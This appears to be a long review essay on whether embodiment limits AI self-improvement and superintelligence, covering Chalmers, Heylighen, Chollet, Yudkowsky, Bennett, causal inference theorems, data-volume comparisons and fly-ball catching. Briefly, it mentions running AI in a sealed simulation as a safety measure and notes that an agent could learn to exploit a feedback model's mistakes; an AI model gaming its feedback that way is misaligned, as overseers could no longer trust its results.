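Several critics have argued that a system without a body might reach general intelligence and still be unable to make itself superintelligent. They mostly dispute the fourth step in the case for scaling, that intelligent machines will design still better machines. Much of the debate concerns David Chalmers's version, which he set out in numbered premises.

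### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human, and *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is short:

1. People will build AI.
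2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. Therefore AI++ will come to exist.

Chalmers allows centuries for premise 1 and decades for each of premises 2 and 3. He also sets aside "defeaters", such as nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build such machines.

For premise 1, he argues that the brain is a machine, which engineers will in time be able to emulate, and that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers who have it should manage it too. Premise 2 depends on whether the method that first produces AI can be improved. Parents can't produce geniuses by getting better at ordinary reproduction, but programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm, so if a machine reaches human-level intelligence by learning, a more intelligent one should soon follow.

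Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*: a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than its designer, capability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He still finds the thesis plausible, because small differences between designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, and an average person designs nothing comparable.

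These premises don't require the machines to be cut off from the world. Chalmers introduces isolation later, as a safety measure, when he suggests that developers first run AI in a simulated world with as little information as possible passing in or out. He concludes that a perfectly sealed world is impossible or pointless, since people must at least observe a system to get any use from it. He also grants that the power of the computer running the simulation would limit any intelligence explosion inside it.

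### Heylighen's brain in a vat

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen attacked the argument in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). His title refers to the philosophers' fantasy of a brain that scientists keep alive in a tank. He makes three main points:

- Intelligence grows out of high-bandwidth interaction with the world through senses and movement, and a sealed program has no such interaction.
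- Values come from evolution and experience. A system without them has no basis for preferring one change to itself over another.
- Self-improvement tends to converge on a limit instead of exploding.

Heylighen illustrates the third point with repeated square roots:

100 → 10 → 3.16 → 1.78 → 1.33 → … → 1

Taking square roots repeatedly applies each step to the result of the previous one, as self-improvement would, but the numbers settle at 1. This outcome depends on the choice of operation. Multiplying repeatedly by 1.1 is just as recursive, and it gives 100, 110, 121 and so on without limit. The proportionality thesis holds that self-improvement is more like the multiplication. Heylighen holds that it is more like the square root, but by choosing that operation he assumes the diminishing returns that he needs to establish.

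Taken literally, the example also has every machine designing a worse one. It makes more sense to read the numbers as improvement factors, with the first redesign making the system 100 times as capable, the next 10 times, and so on. The gains then fade away, but the total is

100 × 10 × 3.16 × 1.78 × … = 100^(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 100² = 10,000

A converging process can therefore level off far above the human level. But if the first gain is only 10%, the same rule levels off at 1.1² times the starting level, a total gain of 21%. Heylighen would need evidence about the size of the gains, which the example cannot provide.

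From his three points, Heylighen predicted that a confined AI would at best become a sophisticated expert system, a program that answers specialist questions from stored knowledge. AI systems that prove theorems no mathematician had proved already do more than that, but they don't settle whether he was right, because they learned from human writing and so were never confined in his sense.

He still expected superhuman intelligence to emerge, but as a "Global Brain", a self-organising network of people, computers and other technology. Similar ideas are now common among people who expect superintelligence. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) says that an intelligence explosion has already begun, partly in teams of people and AI agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes coordination among many AI agents as a plausible route to superintelligence, and notes that slow communication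 usually prevents large human organisations from planning centrally. Agents that exchange information faster might not have that problem. Scaling could also enlarge such a network, since more computation can run more agents.

### Chalmers's reply and its price

*The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) answers that if a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, AI "can simply build them in". Developers could put the system in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain. Chalmers gives the same answer about values. Heylighen's only reason for thinking an AI would lack them is that they need a rich environment, so the objection does not apply to an AI that has one.

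Chalmers concedes that simulating a brain and its surroundings takes more resources than simulating a brain alone. As a rough estimate, he allows until the end of this century for simulating the brain's cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure, and a third for embodiment and interaction with the environment. He therefore accepts the efficiency claim, with a delay of up to a hundred years. His conclusion still holds because he claimed only that superintelligence would arrive within centuries, but a delay that long would matter a great deal to anyone who expects it within a decade. His estimate is for brain emulation, however, and we can infer little from it about language models, which companies build differently.

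His two options also differ in a way that he does not discuss. A robot among other agents is not isolated, so Heylighen could accept it. A simulated world can be sealed, but it contains only what its builders put in and whatever follows from that. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, state the relevant limit, a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality:

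I(*M*; *Y*) ≤ I(*M*; *D*, *B*)

Here *M* is an unknown mechanism in the world, *D* is the system's observations, *B* is its background knowledge, and *Y* is the conclusions it draws from them. *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. However long the system thinks, its conclusions cannot contain more information about *M* than its observations and background knowledge did.

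But a system may be far below that ceiling. Zenil and his co-authors give the example of a row of 1,024 digits, all zeros except for a single 1. The full row contains 10 bits of information about where the 1 is, but a learner with time to inspect only half the digits gets 5.5 bits on average. More computation recovers the rest without new data. Scaling can therefore keep producing discoveries from a fixed body of evidence for some time, and nobody knows how much remains to be found in what people have already recorded.

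### What happens in closed loops

Research on models that learn from their own output gives better support for Heylighen's third point than square roots do. Suppose a developer trains a successor model *R* only to reproduce the output of its predecessor *Q*. Zenil and colleagues write its expected loss as

H(*Q*) + D(*Q* ‖ *R*)

The first term is the unpredictability of *Q*'s output, which training cannot change. The second measures how far *R* differs from *Q*, and it is smallest when *R* is an exact copy. Perfect training would therefore make *R* no better than *Q*. With a finite sample of *N* outputs the result is worse, because rare outputs drop out by chance. In the simplest model, each round removes on average 1/*N* of the remaining diversity.

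*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which revise their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) describes a coding agent that creates its own exercises from a fixed set of software projects and finds fewer new weaknesses to work on over time. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that closed loops with no outside input degrade, but that no practical system needs to run one.

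A system can work without people and still be open to correction. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a proof checker rejects a faulty proof, regardless of the system's own assessment. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative and matches what people outside want, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough computation and memory. He imagines a sealed program that earns a point for each new proof that passes the checker, accumulates useful lemmas, and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when he wrote.

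In mathematics, then, a checker can serve the function that Heylighen assigned to values, even for a program with no evolutionary history or body. Schaul acknowledges that his example avoids most of the difficulty of providing feedback. For most other work, feedback inside a sealed system would come from a model, and the agent could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

In theory, a small amount of outside data can be enough to correct a model's errors. In a simple model by Zenil and colleagues, each round of training mixes some data from the world with the model's own output. If the share of outside data falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the model's original error still disappears in the long run, but if it falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains permanently. Chen and colleagues say nobody has worked out how little contact with the world is enough for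 real systems.

They also describe A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks, with no person involved, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, its internal test scores kept reaching new highs while its external results stayed flat, so it stopped relying on the internal scores and changed its search. A sealed system would have had no external results to compare with its internal scores.

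### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a similar case for a wider audience in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He argues that intelligence is situational, meaning that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He doubts that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in the body of an octopus, and he notes that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more.

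Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet point by point in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but says Chollet never shows that it needs a lot. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, he argues, the delay would hardly matter. On children in the wild, he argues that children reliably had company as the human brain evolved, so there was no selection for brains that develop without it. Engineers might have reason to design a mind that can.

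Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is far more orderly than a random draw from all possible problems, and illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

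(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next flip. The rule has no advantage on a fair coin, but with enough flips it can estimate the bias of any other coin, whereas a fixed estimate of 73% is right only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule is therefore more general than the fixed estimate, and a person who also notices a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails is more general still. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) makes the related point that intelligence explosion arguments need intelligence to exist only "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist".

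Chalmers's 2010 argument can be made without the concept of intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. The second requirement is easier to doubt. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that minds fall on a single scale, and warns against inferring broad ability from excellence at one type of task. Programming ability might therefore grow explosively while physical skill lagged behind, as the domain claim would predict.

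Chollet next argues that the most intelligent people do not gain proportionate power over the world, so their environment must hold them back. Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all nearly alike, and that the same reasoning applied to chimpanzees would have shown that no animal could ever walk on the Moon. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This is good evidence that a single system can overtake a civilisation's accumulated knowledge when the rules are fixed and known. It is weaker evidence about science, where, as Zenil and colleagues observe, investigators often have to work out what to measure before they can define success.

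Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether self-improving processes speed up. Chollet counts science as one such process and says its progress has been roughly linear, with physics advancing about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the fifty years before. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent history but blames human institutions, and he points out that the world economy has grown exponentially. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but thinks science has been accelerating, because scientists use its results to build better tools. This disagreement is hard to settle because there is no agreed unit of scientific progress.

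Yudkowsky accepts that a lack of experiments could slow AI progress. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but could do no new physics or biology experiments, AI might advance only 50 times as fast, which would still be a very large speed-up.

Towell reports in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that Chollet has since described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, improving intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and at some point the ball is nearly perfect. Even if this is right, a limit on learning efficiency does not limit what a system can achieve, because two equally efficient learners will differ greatly in ability if one has a thousand times the experience, memory and speed.

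### Bennett's computational dualism

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) also measures intelligence by efficiency of learning, but he starts by arguing that claims about what a superintelligent program would do are ill-defined, because a program does nothing until hardware interprets it.

His main example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that favours the simplest explanations of its observations and picks the actions that should bring the most reward. An explanation's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it, which depends on the computer the program is written for. For a system that only predicts, changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. But Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that, for an agent that acts, the choice of computer undermines the proofs that AIXI is optimal. An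 agent's early actions affect what it later sees, so it may never meet the evidence that would correct a bad starting assumption.

Bennett writes the performance of an AI system as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ the interpreter and *f*₃ the world, including any body. In his view, calling *f*₁ intelligent on its own repeats Descartes's separation of mind from body, a mistake he calls "computational dualism".

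Bennett's alternative treats the mind as part of its environment. Each physical system has a *vocabulary*, a finite set of facts that it can embody. A task consists of some inputs and the correct ways of completing them, and a policy is a constraint on how the system completes them. The *weakness* of a policy is the number of completions it allows. Bennett argues that the weakest policy that fits the known examples is the most likely to work on new cases, because it is no more specific than it has to be. The best possible learner combines the weakest correct policy with a vocabulary that makes such weak policies available, so a poor vocabulary limits even perfect software. Because vocabularies are finite, and large ones can make tasks intractable, Bennett expects general AI to be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

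The comparison, though, is with theoretical ideals such as AIXI, which no real computer could run. Bennett doesn't calculate how close humans come to his upper bound, so they could be far below it. His proof also gives every task equal probability. One could object, much as Yudkowsky does to the no free lunch theorem, that the tasks people care about are not a random sample. Bennett's complaint about software hardly matters if superintelligence is defined by performance, because a benchmark score already comes from a particular program running on particular chips in a particular setting. If hardware and sensors are the bottleneck, engineers can improve those too.

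### Sealed systems and superintelligence

Only a convergence argument could rule out superintelligence altogether, and it would have to show that the limit on intelligence is close to the human level. Neither Heylighen nor Bennett shows this, and Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence from a network. Chollet accepts that civilisation may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any one person, but he denies that such a brain could then quickly surpass the civilisation that built it. His denial is close to the speed claim.

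Their other objections apply mainly to a mind that develops in isolation, which AI companies are not building. Language models learn from text written by people with bodies, and AI agents run code, search the web and get corrections from users. Whether this is enough contact with the world depends partly on how much a system can learn from records of what others did, without acting itself.

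## What a system can learn without acting on the world

An infant who pushes a cup off a table, watches it fall and does it again is running an experiment. A model that trains on a fixed set of data cannot run experiments. Researchers who study causality have worked out what such a learner cannot discover. These limits depend on how the data were produced, and adding more data of the same kind does not remove them.

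### Observation and intervention

An observation records the value a variable happens to take, while an intervention acts on the variable to set its value. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl explains the difference with a shop's sales data. The data can show that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but not what will happen if the shop doubles the price, because customers will react to the change. Pearl writes *do*(*X* = *x*) for the act of setting *X* to *x*.

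Two small models make the problem exact. Each has two variables, *X* and *Y*, which can be 0 or 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How the values arise | *X* is a fair coin and *Y* copies *X* | A hidden fair coin sets both *X* and *Y* |
| How often both are 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How often both are 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that *Y* = 1 when *X* happens to be 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that *Y* = 1 after *do*(*X* = 1) | 1 | 1/2 |

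Someone who only watches will see *X* and *Y* agree every time under either model, so a billion more rows of data will not help them tell the models apart. Someone who can set *X* will soon know which model is true. Under B, if they set *X* to 1 ten times, the chance that *Y* = 1 every time is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand.

Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if someone acts) and counterfactuals (what would have happened if someone had acted differently). Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). The theorem generalises the two-model example by showing that, for almost all causal models, complete knowledge of the associations is not enough to answer every question about interventions. "Almost all" means that a model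 picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

An observer may still be able to answer some questions about interventions, and extra assumptions help. For example, anyone who knows that *X* comes before *Y* and that the two have no hidden common cause can rule out model B. But that knowledge can't come from the observed values. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models with *n* variables in which the missing information grows in proportion to *n*², even if the observer has unlimited data. That is a worst case, and ordinary situations may be easier.

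### Text as a record of other people's experiments

Pearl concluded that systems which only fit observed data cannot reason about actions or experiments. A text-only model learns passively, since in training it only predicts words, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, distinguish passive learning from learning from observational data. Data are observational only if no one, including the learner, intervened on the variables. Someone who reads a laboratory report learns passively about other people's interventions, and a text-only model's training data can include such reports.

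Suppose a language model's training text includes the sentence "I set *X* to 1 twenty times, and *Y* was 1 every time." A reader who trusts it can rule out model B almost as confidently as the person who ran the trials. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging contain many such sentences, so the causal hierarchy theorem does not apply to text as simply as it applies to a table of sales. Learning causes from text still depends on people having done the right experiments and reported them correctly.

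Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a passive learner could learn to experiment. Each round of their first study had a new random causal network of five variables, A to E. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. A neural network learned only by imitating records of the expert. In those records, D never influenced E, even indirectly.

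In the test rounds, the network chose its own interventions, and D now strongly influenced E. The network still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy significantly better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations absent from its training.

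The researchers then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture made an object rewarding. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of these properties, but Chinchilla could solve rounds in which the third mattered. It did so only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

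The worlds were easy, with few variables, no feedback loops and a short list of possible experiments. The records came from an expert who always experimented well. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies. Every learner in the study could also intervene during the test, and in follow-up experiments, watching alone was not enough then.

A system can therefore learn from text how to experiment, but it must intervene or have someone else intervene to find out something no one has recorded. It can run some experiments without a body, such as editing a line of code and running the program again. Experiments on chemicals or bridges need a person or a robot to do the physical work, and the system has to wait for the result.

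### What a capable agent must have learned

The two models also show why causal knowledge matters for performance. Suppose somebody has set *X* to 1, and an agent can either take 75 cents or bet on *Y* and win a dollar if *Y* is 1. The bet is worth a dollar in model A and 50 cents in model B. An agent with only the observed data cannot tell the models apart, so it must choose the same way in both. Taking the 75 cents earns 25 cents less than betting in model A, and betting earns 25 cents less on average than taking the money in model B. This shortfall from the best possible expected result is called regret.

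Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that if an agent keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model becomes exact as regret falls to zero. In the proof, they mix two changes and vary the proportions until the agent switches from one decision to another. The switching point depends on the environment's probabilities, and enough of these points reveal the whole causal structure.

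Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor cannot learn by making random decisions and seeing who recovers, so to decide well, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

The theorem assumes that the agent copes with changes to every variable in the environment, which few real agents do. It also assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment in ways that matter to the outcome. This excludes most of what a body does, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

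Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this is good support for one complaint about scaling. If the training data do not determine the causal structure, no amount of computation will make a system robust in this sense. The remedy is either data that include interventions or sound assumptions about causes, but a robot's own movements are only one source of such data.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. By a world model they mean an estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They consider agents that can handle sequences of up to *n* subgoals. For each such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Anyone who can see how the agent would act for each goal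 can then work out *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with *P* = 1/2 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 if the agent can handle 10 subgoals in a row, about 0.07 if it can handle 101, and about 0.02 if it can handle 1,001. The proof uses goals that the agent can satisfy in either of two ways. The agent's choice shows which way is more likely to work, and many such choices can be combined to estimate the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities fairly accurately, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

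This result counts against the replacement thesis, the view that cognitive science can do without inner representations. Richens and colleagues dispute Rodney Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model. Under their assumptions, Brooks is wrong about agents that can achieve many long-range goals. He may be right about simpler agents, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern the next step. A steam governor is close to such an agent, since it only corrects the present speed.

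The theorem covers only environments that the agent can observe fully and whose rules stay the same. It shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learned, so the model could come from physical experience, simulation or text.

Richens and colleagues conclude that in some domains nobody can learn a good enough model in advance, so an agent there will have to learn as it goes. It can learn only as fast as the environment responds. This conclusion, a version of the speed claim, does favour critics of rapid progress.

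### Learning meaning from form alone

The results so far concern causes, but the symbol grounding problem raises a similar question about meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller put it in a form that computer scientists could analyse by asking whether a system that reads only program code, and never sees a program run, could learn what the code does. One reply is that programmers often write assertions, lines stating that two expressions have the same value, which give a reader indirect evidence of what the expressions mean.

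Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied an idealised learner that can ask whether any two expressions are equal in a given context. They first showed that if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can reproduce the relations of meaning perfectly. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, and uses that string's position as the meaning. "2+2" and "4" then get the same number.

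The negative result concerns languages in which an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a set of languages that differ only in a secret number *M*, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages check whether some number *n* is smaller than *M*. If the learner tries 1, 10 and 1,000 and gets "true" each time, *M* could be infinite or 1,001. No finite number of questions can settle this, so the learner can never be certain that "*n* is smaller than *M*" always means the same as "true".

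This is a fairly weak argument for embodiment. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they suspect that a similar result holds. Their standard also allows no mistakes in any context, however remote. If *n* has an upper limit, the difficulty disappears, because the learner can halve the range with each question and needs only about 20 questions for a limit of a million. A robot that had to test one value of *n* at a time could never be certain that *M* was infinite either, because its evidence would also be finite.

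### How much data a child receives

Even if text contains the right kind of evidence, it might contain too little of it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in 2024 with a comparison that appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. A large language model at that time trained on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each. The totals are

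child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

model: 10^13 × 2 = 2 × 10^13 bytes

The child has received nearly 60 times as much, although a person would need 170,000 years to read the text at eight hours a day. LeCun infers that people get most of their knowledge from observing and interacting with the world, and that language carries too little information for a model to learn how the world works by predicting words. He accepts that a simulated world could provide what is missing, so he is not making the impossibility claim.

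In 2026 he put the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10^14 bytes each, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. That is five times his earlier figure for text and about a tenth of his earlier figure for the child, which implies that the child takes in less than 2 megabytes a second over the same waking hours. His remaining argument is that video contains information about gravity and motion that text lacks, which doesn't depend on counting bytes.

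Counting bytes is misleading in any case, because it measures how much a channel can carry and not how much a learner gets out of it. Much of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment before. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much information people actually use. A skilled typist manages 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

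2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Other activities give similar figures. Tetris players reach about 7 bits a second, and champions who memorise packs of cards reach about 18. The highest estimates, for reading and for recognising objects, are between 28 and 50. At 10 bits a second, the child's 16,000 hours come to about 72 megabytes, which reverses LeCun's comparison because the child then takes in less data than a language model is trained on.

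| What the comparison counts | Child of four | Training text | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the optic nerve (LeCun, 2024) | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes | 2 × 10^13 bytes | Child, by 58 times |
| Visual input (LeCun, 2026) | 10^14 bytes | 10^14 bytes | Equal |
| Information used in behaviour, at 10 bits a second | 7 × 10^7 bytes | 2 × 10^13 bytes | Text, by 280,000 times |

The last row is no fairer than the first, since it compares what a child uses with everything in the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) also explains that the rate measures only how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so the rate doesn't include it.

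This leaves out much of what interests embodied cognition researchers. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but added that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's summary of his comment, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

Zheng and Meister considered whether people also absorb far more than they can report. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their brains partly rewired to match. Even if the kittens learned the new range perfectly, they gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example could also support LeCun, because the kittens needed a great deal of visual experience to learn those 2 bits. Learning a small amount of information may therefore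 require a lot of data, and neither LeCun's figures nor Zheng and Meister's show how much text it would take to teach the same thing.

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words. LeCun's figure for a model's training text, 10^13 tokens, is more than 100,000 times as large. Having a body is one possible reason children need less language.

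So far the evidence for that explanation is mixed. Sight, at least, is not essential to learning language. Blind children learn it largely without difficulty, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the report on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. However, the report also cites studies that link sight to faster learning. Adding images to small language models has not reliably improved their language, and *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) notes that it can lower their grammar scores.

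Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, suggests that the gap may instead arise because children get more out of each additional stretch of speech as they grow older. Language models show constant proportional returns, even when they train on speech addressed to children. Children's growing efficiency could come from having a body, but it could also come from a better way of learning.

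A model can also learn to connect words with things from passive data. Scientific American describes one that trained on 61 hours of video stills and speech from a camera on the head of a child called Sam. It learned to match many words with the right pictures without ever choosing where to look. Sam had made those choices, so the model benefited from a child's movements much as a text-only model benefits from other people's experiments.

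### The value of choosing one's own data

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that a robot may learn faster by controlling its own inputs. In their view, a program without a body could acquire the same knowledge of cause and effect from enough relevant data, though assembling that data might take great effort. If they are right, this advantage of having a body supports the efficiency claim but not the impossibility claim.

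The causal hierarchy theorem adds a condition to their answer. The dataset must include the results of interventions, or the learner must have other grounds for ruling out some causes. As the two models showed, a large dataset of observations alone is not enough.

Choosing which tests to run can make learning far more efficient. Suppose a machine fails above some setting between 1 and 1,000,000. An engineer who chooses each test can find the exact setting in about 20 tests by halving the range each time. Someone who only reads records of tests at random settings would typically need a million or more. Few real problems are this simple, but the example shows why a learner that relies on whatever tests other people happened to run might need much more data.

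But the engineer's advantage comes from choosing the tests, and software can choose tests too. Beaulieu and Kriegman see no reason in principle why physical movement should be more informative than other kinds of action, except for physical problems. A language model that takes part in conversations affects how people use language, and Beaulieu and Kriegman regard this as a linguistic counterpart of having a body.

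They do think that living bodies have something present robots lack, and they call machines that look alive without it "glamour muscles". An organism helps to build and maintain its own body, and it can develop senses that nobody planned. The cyberneticist Gordon Pask achieved something similar with metal circuits that grew in a chemical solution. He supplied energy to the circuits whose output responded somewhat to vibration, and they grew into working sound sensors that no one had designed. An image classifier will never start to sense temperature in this way, even if temperature would help it to classify. Engineers can give it a thermometer, but a person or another system first has to work out that temperature matters.

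## Behavioural experiments on the body's part in perception and language

Causal theory shows what a learner can gain by acting on the world, but we need experiments to find out how far people's perception and understanding depend on their bodies. The evidence of this dependence is strong for catching a ball and much weaker for understanding a sentence.

### Catching a fly ball

A baseball outfielder may stand 75 metres from the batter and see the ball only as a speck. One theory is that the fielder estimates the ball's initial speed and direction, simulates its flight, and runs to where it will land. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman proposed a simpler method, in which the fielder only has to watch how quickly the ball rises in view.

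Suppose there is no air resistance, and the ball leaves the bat at the fielder's eye height and returns to that height *T* seconds later. After *t* seconds it is *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2 above eye level, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is *v* and the fielder is standing where it will land, the horizontal distance between them is *v*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of the ball's elevation angle γ is the height divided by this distance:

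tan γ = [*gt*(*T* − *t*)/2] / [*v*(*T* − *t*)] = *gt* / 2*v*

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate, *g*/2*v*. For a fielder standing anywhere else, *T* − *t* does not cancel, so the rate changes. The table gives the tangent for a ball that travels horizontally at 15 metres a second and stays in the air for four seconds.

| Seconds after the hit | Fielder where the ball will land | Fielder 10 m too far back | Fielder 10 m too far forward |
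|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 2.94 |

According to *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics*, a ball will fly over the fielder if its rise in the fielder's view speeds up, and will land in front of the fielder if that rise slows down.

A fielder who starts in the wrong place can use the same rule to reach the right one. If the fielder runs so that the tangent always equals *ct*, for any constant *c*, the horizontal distance to the ball must be

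[*gt*(*T* − *t*)/2] / *ct* = *g*(*T* − *t*) / 2*c*

This distance shrinks to zero at time *T*, just as the ball comes down. The fielder doesn't need to work out *v*, *T* or the landing point, but must be able to run fast enough. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

Real balls meet air resistance, and many go to one side of the fielder. McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2006), in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, explain that the strategy still works if the fielder keeps the angle of gaze rising but below 90 degrees, and controls how fast the gaze turns sideways. They analysed film of five cricketers who each caught 40 tennis balls from a machine. On every catch the angle rose at a decreasing rate, as it should if its tangent rises steadily. The cricketers were still running at about 1.5 metres a second just before the catch, and practice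 did not significantly change this, so they had evidently not learned where the balls would land and gone there to wait.

Other theories predict similar running paths, so Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested players with virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible trajectories. Twelve varsity baseball and softball players chased the balls while wearing head-mounted displays (Brown University, 2010). The players kept moving forward or backward to cancel the optical acceleration. Warren concluded that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

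The strategy also predicts some mistakes. In *Paradoxical pop-ups*, McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008) calculated that strong backspin can make a very high ball stall or even loop near the top of its flight. A fielder who follows the optical rule will then run back and forth, as professional infielders sometimes do. This evidence is weaker than that from the virtual balls, because a fielder who mentally simulated an ordinary flight would also misjudge such a ball.

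Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, use the outfielder as a model case of the replacement thesis. They argue that fielders don't need an internal simulation because how they run is linked to what they see. A fielder who had predicted the landing spot would run straight to it, they argue, but real fielders usually run along a curve.

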